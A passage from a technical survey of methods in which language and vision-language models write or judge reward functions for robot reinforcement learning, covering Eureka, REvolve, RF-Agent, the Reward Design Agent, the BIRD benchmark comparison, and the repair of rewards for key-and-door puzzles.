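P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If the current rewards are 2 for A and 1 for B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the vision-language model picks A. If it picks B instead, training lowers r(A) and raises r(B). After enough comparisons, r can score images that the vision-language model has not compared.

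Comparisons avoid the need to define what a rating of 3 out of 5 means, but each one provides less information than a rating. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, consider preferences from vision-language models often too sparse for fine control. The model's blind spots can also affect its comparisons. For example, asking for a preference won't help if the model can't tell a toy on a towel from a toy just above the towel.

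### Large models in fast simulators

*Reward Design Agent* also points out that running large reward models inside simulators takes a lot of computation. In its tabletop experiments, each policy trained for 50 million steps across 2,048 copies of the environment. If a vision-language model took a tenth of a second to evaluate each step, a single copy of the model would need about 58 days to evaluate one policy-training run. The simulator would also have to draw an image for every step, which is unnecessary when the reward is computed from positions and speeds.

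Judging only the end of each attempt takes far less time. With attempts of 70 steps, the same model would need about 20 hours, but the robot would get no guidance along the way. RL-VLM-F keeps the guidance and avoids most of the computation by training a small reward network on the large model's answers. On a real robot, the scoring time hardly matters. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained for only 6,000 steps per task, or roughly 90 attempts if each ran to the limit, and the arm took far longer to move than a model would take to score the result.

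### Correcting a learned reward

When a handwritten reward goes wrong, an engineer can usually find the term responsible. If a robot collects points for holding the toy monkey above the towel, the engineer can require the gripper to be open and the toy to be at rest. A learned reward model with 8 billion parameters has no such term to edit, so someone has to collect and label videos of hovering, retrain the model and check that its other scores haven't become worse.

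A shared reward model spreads this work over many tasks, but its mistakes can also affect many tasks. A wrong weight in the reward for one drawer affects only that drawer, whereas a model that scores hovering as placing may do so in every task that involves putting something down. *Reward Design Agent* argues for having a model write the reward as code instead, partly because reward models are hard to correct and take a lot of compute to run. Code runs quickly in a simulator, and people can read and change it.

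## Can language models write the reward function?

Black-box search can adjust the numbers in a reward, but somebody has to write the terms first. Even Niekum's genetic programming, which built its own formulas, started from a short list of inputs that a person had chosen. A large language model can write the terms as well as the weights because it was trained on a great deal of text and code. It receives a task description and the code of the simulated environment, which names everything a reward could use, such as fingertip positions or an object's rotation. It returns the reward function as a short program.

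When the robot or the task changes, the designer can give the language model the new description and code and have it write another reward function, so the old one no longer has to work in the new setting.

### Templates, then free code

*Language to Rewards* (Yu and colleagues, 2023) left much of the writing to people. One language model filled in a template describing how the robot should move, and a second turned that description into calls to ready-made reward functions and set their parameters. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) point out in *REvolve* that people had to write the templates for each type of robot body.

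Text2Reward, by Xie and colleagues, appeared the same year and used no templates. The model wrote one reward function at a time, directly in Python, and revised it after a person commented on the trained policy.

### Eureka step by step

Eureka, which Ma and colleagues also published in 2023, turned the process into an automatic search. It used GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and worked like this:

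1. A script extracts the parts of the environment's code that define the state and the actions, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code, the task description and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of each other.
3. The program trains a policy under each reward that runs without errors and measures its task score.
4. It keeps the reward with the best task score and compiles a report on it. The report lists the value of each reward term, and the task score, at several points during training.
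5. GPT-4 receives the best reward and the report, and writes 16 modified versions.

Eureka runs five separate searches for each environment, and each search has five rounds of 16 rewards. That makes 400 rewards, and each needs a policy-training run unless its code crashes. This was feasible because the simulator ran on graphics processors, which made training up to a thousand times faster.

Writing 16 rewards at once also protects the search against faulty code. If each reward had an 80% chance of crashing, all 16 would crash only about 3% of the time. In every environment that Ma and colleagues tried, at least one of the first 16 ran.

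The report in step 4 matters because a low task score doesn't reveal what is wrong with a reward. Suppose a robot hand has to turn an object, and the report shows that the reward term for holding it soon reached its maximum while the term for turning it stayed near zero. The model can infer that the hand is holding the object still, and make the reward for turning easier to earn. When Ma and colleagues removed the values of the individual terms and reported only the task score, the average result on nine tasks fell by 28.6%. The report also shows how a particular learning algorithm responded to the reward, which is useful because a reward that suits one algorithm may not suit another.

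### How one reward changed

In an example from the paper, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. The table compares GPT-4's first reward with a later version.

| Term | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the target orientation | exp(−20 × mismatch) | 0.5 × exp(−30 × mismatch) |
| Distance from the object to the nearest fingertip | distance | 0.3 × exp(−10 × distance) |
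| Object spinning faster than 0.5 | none | −0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)) |

The first distance term had the wrong sign, so the hand got more reward for keeping its fingers away from the object. The new term is highest when a fingertip is at the object and falls to about a third of that at a distance of 0.1. The model also made the orientation curve steeper and added a penalty for spinning. Black-box search could have made only one of these changes, the steeper curve.

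The "angular velocity penalty" looks wrong too, at least as printed, because it does the opposite of what its name suggests. It is largest just above the speed limit and shrinks as the object spins faster, from 0.12 points at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5. Eureka chooses rewards by the task score of the trained policy, so a misleadingly named term can be kept as long as the policy scores well.

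### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 robots. Nine tasks came from Isaac Gym, a simulator with walking robots, a flying robot and several robot arms and hands. The other 20 required a pair of robot hands to do things like pass an object or turn a cup. They compared Eureka's rewards with the benchmarks' own, which reinforcement learning researchers had written by hand.

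Eureka's rewards did better than the handwritten ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the handwritten reward on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the other 20, or 24 of 29.

Normalising was necessary because the Isaac tasks measure success in different units. The formula is:

normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

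Each entry is the task score of a policy after training. "Sparse" means the policy trained on the task score itself, without shaping. If a robot walks at 2 metres per second with the sparse reward, 6 with the handwritten one and 8 with Eureka's, Eureka's normalised score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5, where a score of 1 would match the handwritten reward's result.

All policies in the comparison used PPO with hyperparameters that the benchmarks' developers had tuned for the handwritten rewards, so Eureka's rewards might have done better with their own hyperparameters. But Eureka had the advantage of being able to try 400 rewards per environment, probably far more than the benchmarks' designers had tried by hand.

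These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they depend heavily on the language model. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran Eureka on seven Isaac tasks with 80 rewards per task. Eureka's average normalised score was 0.63 with GPT-4o mini and 2.00 with the larger GPT-4o.

Ma and colleagues also found that Eureka worked well with human input. On every task they tried, starting the search from the handwritten reward did better than using either Eureka or the handwritten reward alone. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. In another test, a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran replaced the automatic report. The resulting policy was a little slower, but a large majority of 20 users preferred its gait to that of the original Eureka policy.

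### Fewer training runs

Eureka trains a policy for every reward that runs, including the bad ones. CARD, the method in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024), avoids some of this training by first testing a new reward on recorded attempts. Suppose a robot opened a drawer in one recorded attempt and failed in another. If the new reward gives the failed attempt the higher return, the language model can revise it without another training run.

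This check, like the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, covers only how a reward ranks finished attempts, so a reward that passes still needs a training run.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined how Eureka used its training runs. In 23% of the Isaac cases, performance got worse during the search. In three quarters of those cases, the language model had changed only the numbers in the reward, not its terms. On the humanoid task, the model kept switching between a few sets of numbers without making progress.

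Their method therefore has the language model write the terms and a separate program tune the weights. The program uses Bayesian optimisation, which predicts the task score of untried weights from the results so far, along with how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries the weights with the highest expected improvement:

expected improvement = average of max(new score − best score so far, 0)

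Suppose the best success rate so far is 60%. One set of weights is certain to give 61%, so its expected improvement is 1 point. Another is equally likely to give 40% or 70%. A bad result wastes only a training run, so the 40% counts as zero improvement rather than a loss. The second set's expected improvement is therefore 5 points, even though its average is only 55%, so the program tries that set.

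Before training, the method also counts how often each term appears in the language model's answers. It discards rewards that only repeat another reward's terms. It gives more tuning to rewards with unusual terms, because these terms may be useful but the model is less likely to have weighted them well.

The table compares the methods after the same number of training runs, then shows how many runs two of them needed to reach their best results. Isaac scores are normalised, and the others are success rates.

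| | Isaac, 9 tasks | Two hands, 20 tasks | ManiSkill2, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | 1.00 | 46% | 43% |
| Text2Reward | 1.55 | 45% | 55% |
| Eureka | 1.61 | 47% | 45% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 3.42 | 68% | 79% |
| Runs needed by Eureka | 69 | 80 | 99 |
| Runs needed by Yang and colleagues' method | 40 | 58 | 32 |

To check that the tuning program was responsible, the researchers gave its job back to the language model but kept the two steps separate, and the results were worse. A language model seems to be good at deciding that a reward needs a penalty for spinning, but less good at choosing whether the penalty's weight should be 0.2 or 0.05.

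R*, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, uses another way to separate designing a reward's structure from setting its parameters. According to *MLREF*, it represents each reward program as a tree of its parts, so it can combine rewards by swapping whole branches. It then sets the parameters using preferences between recorded attempts.

### Keeping more than the best reward

After each round, Eureka keeps one reward and discards the other 15, including any good terms they contain. A discarded reward might have had an excellent distance term but a bad penalty.

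Hazra and colleagues designed REvolve to keep a more varied collection of rewards, which it divides into several groups. To make a new reward, GPT-4 either changes one term of an existing reward or combines the best terms of two. The new reward stays if its policy scores at least as well as the average of its group. Rewards occasionally move between groups, which helps stop the search from settling on one idea too early.

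REvolve also replaces the task score with human judgement. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka needs a task score, but anyone who could write a good one for a task like driving could probably write a good reward too. In REvolve, people watch pairs of 30-to-40-second videos and choose the better driving. The program turns their choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players and give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. People also tick boxes for what was good or bad, and GPT-4 gets this feedback when it revises the reward.

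Hazra and colleagues report that REvolve produced better policies than Eureka for driving, humanoid running and opening a door with a robot hand, using the same number of rewards. But REvolve needs people to judge the policies in every round. When Gao and colleagues ran it with an automatic task score instead, it averaged 2.03, practically the same as Eureka's 2.00. They used other tasks, but the result suggests that much of REvolve's advantage came from the human judgments.

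RF-Agent, Gao and colleagues' own method, keeps every reward in a tree, where each new reward branches off from the one it modifies. To decide which branch to extend, the program follows the highest value of:

results so far + λ × (bonus for rarely tried branches + the model's own estimate)

The results include those of a reward's descendants, so a mediocre reward that led to a good one still gets credit. The last part is the language model's guess at how likely the reward is to produce an expert policy, which helps early on, when most task scores are near zero. λ shrinks during the search, so the program explores at first and later concentrates on the best branches. The model then gets one of several instructions, such as to change a term, change only the weights, borrow from a successful reward elsewhere in the tree, or write one unlike any in the tree.

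*MLREF* stores individual terms instead of whole rewards. Each term has a name, a description of its purpose and code, and the language model can add, delete, repair or replace one without changing the others. After each round, the program merges the terms from the versions that did well. If every version scored clearly below the best so far, the program returns to the previous collection of terms.

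*MLREF* sets the weights by combining the language model's assessment with the correlation between each term and the task score during training. This requires no extra training runs, but a term can rise with the task score without having helped to raise it. In a walking task, for example, a term for forward speed will rise whenever the robot learns to walk faster, whatever caused the improvement.

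*RF-Agent* and *MLREF* both report large gains in the average normalised score on seven Isaac tasks. Most of the gain comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The handwritten reward scored 0.11 there and the sparse reward 0.04, and normalising divides by the difference, which is only 0.07. RF-Agent's score of 0.79 therefore becomes 10.7, while its normalised scores on the other six tasks are between 1.0 and 2.1. The last column below averages only those six, using the published task scores.

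| Experiment | Method | All seven tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RF-Agent*, with GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | REvolve, automatic version | 2.03 | 1.11 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| *MLREF*, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead in its own experiment is much smaller, and Eureka comes first in the *MLREF* experiment. MLREF's cabinet score of 0.997 out of 1, compared with 0.397 for Eureka, is still an achievement, but one task can't show that a method is better in general. On ten two-handed tasks, where the results are plain success rates, MLREF averaged 71%, Eureka 66% and RF-Agent 65%, though MLREF had the best result on only two of the ten.

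RF-Agent's advantage is clearer with the smaller GPT-4o mini. Excluding the cabinet task, it scores about 1.25, compared with 0.83 for Eureka. A careful search may matter more when the language model is weak. RF-Agent doesn't reduce the number of training runs, though, which Gao and colleagues leave to future work.

*R^2E* (2026) gives the language model one role for exploring new rewards and others for protecting and improving good ones. It lists two open questions: how to learn from failed rewards and when to stop searching.

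### Watching what the policy does

All the automatic methods above evaluate a policy by numbers, but very different behaviour can produce the same numbers. The Reward Design Agent (Lee et al., 2026) adds a vision-language model that analyses videos of the policy.

In one of their tasks, a simulated humanoid is instructed to walk up to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead. The task score measures only whether the package arrived, so Eureka couldn't detect the problem, and more rounds of search wouldn't have helped.

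The Reward Design Agent first has GPT-5 split the instruction into subtasks, then searches for a reward over five rounds. GPT-5 writes several rewards, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks plus a large bonus for success. The program trains a policy under each reward and records three attempts per policy. GPT-5 looks at images from each attempt and the values of the reward terms, then gives every subtask a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 and a written explanation. The program keeps the reward with the highest average score. Before the next round, GPT-5 rewrites at most one subtask and revises the reward to fix the failures it described.

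In one round of the package task, the humanoid leaned its upper body against the box and pushed it along that way. GPT-5 gave the subtask of placing both hands on the box a score of 0.5, noting that the hands made only weak contact. It also concluded that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for touching it. It rewrote the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and added this to the code:

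contact with both hands = min(left contact, right contact)

reward for moving the box = forward motion × contact with both hands

If the left hand scores 0.9 for contact and the right hand 0.1, the average is 0.5, but the minimum is 0.1. With the minimum, the humanoid gets only a tenth of the reward for moving the box, so it now gets little reward for pushing with its torso or with one hand.

The humanoid delivered the package reliably from early in the search, but its alignment rating, which measures how well its behaviour followed the instruction, was only 0.30 at that point. Later rounds raised the rating to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka's policy.

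Lee and colleagues tested the method on 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. Eureka used the same language model and the same amount of training:

| | Tabletop success | Tabletop alignment | Humanoid success | Humanoid alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | 74% | 0.68 | 8% | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 87% | 0.87 | slightly above 42% | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 90% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.70 |

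Watching the videos added little on average on the tabletop, where there are fewer ways to succeed by the wrong method. But only the Reward Design Agent learned to plug a charger into a socket, the hardest of the 12 tasks. On the humanoid tasks, it followed the instructions much better than Eureka but succeeded slightly less often.

The researchers added the method's parts to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks, to find out which helped. Eureka alone had an alignment of 0.31 and a success rate of 50%. Continuing each round from the best policy so far raised these to 0.35 and 55%. Adding video analysis raised them to 0.82 and 83%, and splitting the task into subtasks raised them to 0.84 and 100%.

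The method still depends on trying several rewards. Success on these two tasks was 20% with one reward per round, 51% with two and 100% with eight. A full search takes 20 to 40 hours of GPU time for a tabletop task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task. The upper end is about as much as Dierkes and colleagues needed to tune the weights and hyperparameters of their Humanoid.

Rewards for different subtasks can also work against each other. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from trying to throw it. The videos didn't solve this loitering problem. Lee and colleagues suggest giving the policy the current subtask as an input.

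### How far to trust the ratings

In these experiments, GPT-4.1 rated alignment using five videos of each policy, scoring each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that wrote the rewards to reduce bias, but both models come from OpenAI and may miss some of the same problems. The comparison also favours a method that revises its rewards after a model has evaluated the videos, since that is close to what the rating measures.

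A later experiment shows how far such ratings can be off. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to move in particular ways, such as trotting like a horse or walking sideways like a crab. Three vision-language models rated the results from 1 to 5. The researchers also calculated an accuracy score from the simulator's data. For trotting, it combined how well the robot stayed upright, kept to the commanded speed, moved its legs in the right order and moved smoothly. A policy from Language to Rewards was rated 4.61 for its trot, although its accuracy was 10%. The best policy was rated 4.67 and had an accuracy of 87%.

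That policy came from ROOT, the researchers' own method. Like the Reward Design Agent, ROOT uses a model that takes videos as input, but it also keeps a record of every reward it has tried, including failures, and can go back to any of them. Before each new attempt, one language model proposes a change, a second searches the record for objections, and a third decides.

On three of the harder movements, ROOT's average accuracy was 51%. It fell to 11% without the record of earlier attempts, and to 2% without either the record or the videos. Keeping failures where the model can look them up may therefore be part of the answer to the question in *R^2E*. But each figure comes from a single selected policy per task, so repeating the search could give different results.

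Sadikoglu and colleagues also asked people to compare ROOT's policies with the other methods' policies on the same three movements. People preferred ROOT's in 51% to 63% of the comparisons, depending on the movement. They did so even for the crab walk, where Text2Reward had a higher accuracy (65%) than ROOT (48%), so the calculated accuracy evidently doesn't capture everything people look for in a crab walk.

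## Which automated methods hold up when compared on equal terms?

Most papers on language-model reward design report that their own method beats the earlier ones. Their results don't add up to one ranking, because the experiments differ in so many ways:

| Method | Language model | What guided the search | Rewards per search | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | GPT-4 | task score, values of the reward terms | 80 | walking robots, arms, hands |
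| REvolve | GPT-4 Turbo | people's choices between videos | 112 | driving, humanoid running, opening a door |
| RF-Agent | GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini | task score, values of the terms, the model's own estimate | 80 or 512 | walking robots, arms, hands |
| Reward Design Agent | GPT-5 | a model's analysis of videos | 20 or 40 | tabletop arm, humanoid |
| MLREF | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | task score, values of the terms | 27 | walking robots, arms, hands |

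Any one of these differences can affect scores more than the choice of method does. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, switching to a larger language model alone more than tripled Eureka's average score.

The methods also get different numbers of attempts. Eureka's developers ran five searches per task to find a better reward, while *MLREF* runs three and keeps the best search's reward. This matters because the results vary a lot. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) found that the average candidate reward fails, so it takes several runs to find a good one. If each search has a 40% chance of finding a good reward, at least one of three searches will succeed 78% of the time, and at least one of five will succeed 92% of the time.

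### Fourteen methods in one program

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) deals with most of these differences by running the methods in a single program, BIRD (Benchmark for Iterative Reward Design). BIRD describes each method as a list of settings for the outer loop, such as how many rewards to write, what feedback to give the language model and which reward to keep. Methods that share a setting also share the code for it, so accidental differences, such as in how they break ties, can't affect the comparison.

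BIRD covers 14 published methods. The researchers compared six of them (Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R*, CARD and the Reward Design Agent) on 21 tasks from four suites:

- ten Meta-World tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer
- five standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator
- four tasks from Assistax, in which a simulated robot arm helps a patient, for example by feeding them or scratching an itch
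- walking and crawling from HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid

Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Except with CARD, each search had five rounds of eight rewards and trained one policy per reward, making 40 training runs per search. Each run lasted a million steps, or 20 million on Assistax. CARD writes one reward per round and used about a tenth as much training. The researchers repeated every search five or ten times, depending on the suite.

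Within each suite, all methods used the same learning algorithm. For Meta-World and MuJoCo, the researchers chose PPO with default settings because it is fairly weak. A stronger learner solves several of the Meta-World tasks under almost any reasonable reward, which would hide the differences between rewards.

To compare the methods on equal terms, the researchers also had to change them. They gave Eureka half its usual number of rewards per round and RF-Agent five rounds instead of 11. REvolve normally divides its rewards into 13 groups, but they used three groups because there were so few rewards that most of the 13 would have had only one member. They also replaced REvolve's human judges with an automatic score. The comparison therefore tests the methods' ideas on a common budget, and some of the published systems might do better with their original settings.

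### REvolve first, the others close together

REvolve performed best of the six methods on every suite except HumanoidBench, where the Reward Design Agent did better. Among the others, no method consistently beat another by more than the statistical uncertainty.

REvolve's lead is a little surprising, because its automatic version had only matched Eureka in Gao and colleagues' experiment. REvolve evidently doesn't need human judges to do well, but it isn't known why it came first. Its varied collection of rewards could explain the lead, though the researchers found no clear benefit when they added such a collection to other methods.

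The Reward Design Agent was the only one of the six methods that received no scores. It chose rewards by having a model judge images of each policy, and its results were less consistent on Assistax and HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that images are enough to tell whether a robot has pressed a button, but not whether it has washed a patient properly.

CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect from its small training budget. More training runs therefore seem to bring diminishing returns.

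### Why later rounds add less

Extra rounds also brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts their coefficients.

To see how the rewards changed, they measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the reference reward. This measure ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 if two rewards have the same best policies and about 0.7 if they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the language model's rewards were 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference rewards, so they had a lot in common with them, but they didn't get closer over five rounds. Of 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better score either, so a search can improve the policy without rediscovering the reference reward.

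Another experiment tested whether feedback between rounds helps. It fixed the total number of rewards Eureka wrote and varied the number per round. With 16 rewards in total, the split made no difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On the three harder tasks, writing all 16 at once did worst, so feedback helped there. With 80 in total, writing them all at once did about as well as writing eight per round for ten rounds. Enough independent guesses can apparently make up for the missing feedback, at least on tasks like these.

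### Four of thirty design choices

Since the methods were so close, the researchers tested their ingredients separately. They switched on 30 design choices in Eureka, the Reward Design Agent and CARD, wherever each choice applied, and measured the change in score on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Judge a reward by the best policy from its training run instead of the last one. BIRD pauses training up to 20 times to test the policy, and "best" here means the highest return under the reward that the policy is learning from. This presumably helps because a policy can get worse towards the end of training.
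- Give the language model a summary of the feedback.
- Use task success as the score for choosing between rewards.
- Let the language model see the last four turns of its conversation when it writes the next reward.

None of the four requires a complicated search. The choices without a clear benefit include larger collections of rewards, general tips on reward design, the environment's source code, repeated judging by a vision-language model, and feedback on individual reward terms. Ma and colleagues had found that Eureka did much worse without feedback on individual terms, but both findings can be right, since the two experiments used different language models, learners and tasks.

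A choice with "no clear benefit" may still help, because the effects varied widely between tasks and nine tasks are too few to detect a small average gain. With 30 choices to test, about one useless choice would also look helpful by chance.

### Two simple recipes

The researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. They started from the Reward Design Agent and changed one choice, or a few linked ones, at a time, testing each version on four Meta-World tasks that the published methods hadn't fully solved. The last of the 24 versions, ERA-U, had an average success rate 21 percentage points higher than the Reward Design Agent's.

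ERA-U makes five additions. The language model explains the idea behind a reward before writing the code, a step borrowed from RF-Agent. The program uses the best policy from each training run. The model that judges the images gives a finer score and also receives numbers from the simulator. A new reward replaces the current one only if it scores higher.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in selecting rewards by a score instead of a model's judgement. On Meta-World the score is task success, and elsewhere it is the trained policy's return under the reference reward.

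ERA-S ranked first over all 21 tasks and ERA-U second. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat the Reward Design Agent. The paper is inconsistent about whether ERA-U also beat REvolve, so those two are probably close. The order at the top stayed the same without the seven tasks that the researchers had used during development. But a published method had the highest average on seven of the 20 tasks that remain after leaving out one that every method solved.

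This is good evidence that a better result doesn't require a more elaborate search, but weaker evidence that elaborate searches don't help. REvolve has one of the more complicated searches and was the best of the published methods. ERA-U also takes a fair amount of its design from the Reward Design Agent, including the division into subtasks and the analysis of images. Most of ERA-U's lead appeared in the last step, which introduced the new rule for choosing policies, turned off early stopping and increased training all at once.

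The comparison also favored the ERA recipes. The researchers developed them with the same language model and Meta-World learner that they used for the final comparison, although most of the versions they tried had a smaller training budget. The published methods had to run with settings chosen for someone else's experiments. Leaving out the development tasks doesn't remove this advantage. Comparing two learning algorithms on a reward that one team tuned for its own algorithm creates much the same problem. The researchers don't recommend the recipes as finished methods and expect that further search would easily beat them.

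### Does a higher score mean better behaviour?

To check whether the scores reflected what people wanted, two of the paper's authors watched 257 video clips of trained policies. Without knowing which method had produced each policy, they rated how fully it completed the task and how natural it looked. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation is 1 if the two put the clips in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

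| Suite | Clips | Average score | Average human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The low correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, raters scored the policies higher than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching the right place, so the benchmark score probably contains information that the video lacks. On HumanoidBench, raters scored the policies much lower than the benchmark did because they didn't consider the movement to be walking or crawling.

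The HumanoidBench score in this comparison came from the reference reward, which favors an upright or low posture, forward speed and little effort. Nine of the 67 learned policies received more than 75% of the reward needed to count as a success, but the raters found all nine unnatural, with the humanoid flailing its limbs. This is reward hacking, and it happened with a reward that people wrote for the benchmark.

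The researchers also checked whether the strange movements were due to reinforcement learning. They wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the learned ones. The reference rewards evidently don't distinguish these movements from proper walking and crawling, so a search that uses them to select rewards won't favor a natural gait.

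The most alarming case was a policy for scratching a patient's itch. It did well under the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. The policy also scored poorly on Assistax's separate reward for the patient's preferences.

There were only two raters, and both were authors who knew what the study was about. They agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83 on the clips they both rated, but only moderately on naturalness (0.54). They reply that the main finding is negative and that they expect most people would agree with it. This is convincing for HumanoidBench, where the raters gave the lowest possible mark for naturalness in 70 of 73 ratings and were highly confident every time. The hand-written policies also show the flaw in the rewards without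 relying on subjective judgment, and the excessive force was measured. The correlation for Assistax is much less certain, since its interval runs from 0 to 0.76.

Across the suites, people rated 75 clips high for completion, and only 11 of these low for naturalness. All the clips came from automated methods, so we can't tell from the study whether policies trained on handwritten rewards would have looked better.

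The researchers also compared the benchmark scores with ratings from Claude Opus 5, the model that judged policies for ERA-U. On high-scoring policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, nearly twice the average error of the human ratings. A search that relies on such a judge may therefore stop improving once its policies are fairly good, because the ratings are no longer accurate enough to identify the best one.

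### Repairing rewards for key-and-door puzzles

BIRD measures which methods do well but not why a particular reward fails. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, looked at failures in small grid puzzles, where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, and the agents learned with PPO. Two kinds of mistake kept recurring:

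- Reward flooding, where small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One reward gave 0.02 points for each step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved the puzzle about 5% of the time.
- Misunderstanding the environment's code, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for turning and moving.

A third kind, bonuses too small to have any effect, was rarer and harder to identify.

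Wang and colleagues built a diagnostic step to catch these mistakes. The program trains a policy for 500 episodes and applies two rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns that the agent may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The language model gets the warning, the results and its old code, and writes a new version. After at most three revisions, the program trains a new policy for 3,000 episodes.

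In one case, the first reward for the puzzle DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 points for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before the door was open. The last term rewarded the agent for waiting to open the door, and the policy succeeded 29% of the time. The first revision removed that term and rewarded progress across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. After two more revisions and the full training, the success rate was 99%.

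The table shows average success rates over ten repeats:

| Puzzle | No shaping | First reward | After repair | Handwritten reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| UnlockPickup | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The repair made a large difference on the first two puzzles. On the last two, the language model's rewards did worse than no shaping, even after the repair.

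Further tests suggest that the gains came mainly from advice about common mistakes rather than from the warnings. When the language model got only the numerical results, success on KeyCorridor was 12%. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, still without warnings, raised it to 71%. The remaining gap to 87% could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison, giving the language model the list of mistakes and a full description of the environment's code before it wrote its first reward. They tested three language models on two puzzles. After the repair, success on KeyCorridor rose from 84% to 100% with Opus 5 but fell from 52% to 47% with Haiku. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A simple search that wrote two rewards and revised the better one twice, using the same number of language-model calls and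 training episodes, had higher average success than the diagnostic method on both puzzles, though this could also be due to chance. Much of the repair's benefit therefore seems to come from information that a designer could put in the first prompt.

The diagnostic rules can also do harm. In simulated running tasks, the environment doesn't report success, so the success rate is always 0 while the reward is high. The first rule therefore gave a warning every time, and the language model responded by removing useful reward terms. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, the repaired rewards led to an average return of 525, compared with 882 from training on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

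### What it means to beat a human reward

These results are a reason to be cautious about claims that a method beats human experts. In this literature, the "human" result nearly always comes from a policy trained on the reference reward, and some reference rewards are better than others. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the Reward Design Agent easily beat the handwritten rewards on the humanoid tasks, but its policies still failed more than half the time.

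The expert reward used for comparison can also change. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* reports that CARD performed about as well as expert rewards, or better, on 10 of 12 tasks, six of which came from Meta-World. But Meta-World has had two sets of handwritten rewards, and McLean and colleagues found that they can lead to very different success rates. A comparison with an expert reward is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which set it used.

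BIRD's main comparison is between automated methods and leaves out policies trained on the reference rewards, so it doesn't settle the question. Wang and colleagues include handwritten rewards with hand-tuned bonuses. The handwritten reward was slightly ahead on the DoorKey-8×8 puzzle and far behind on KeyCorridor.

With a usable score and dozens of training runs, a language model can often find a reward that leads to a higher score than the benchmark's own reward does. The evidence doesn't show that it designs rewards better than an expert. To test that, researchers would have to give an experienced designer the same 40 training runs and the same feedback, then have other people judge the resulting behaviour as well as the score, and none of these studies reports doing so.

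## What work is left for people once the reward is automated?

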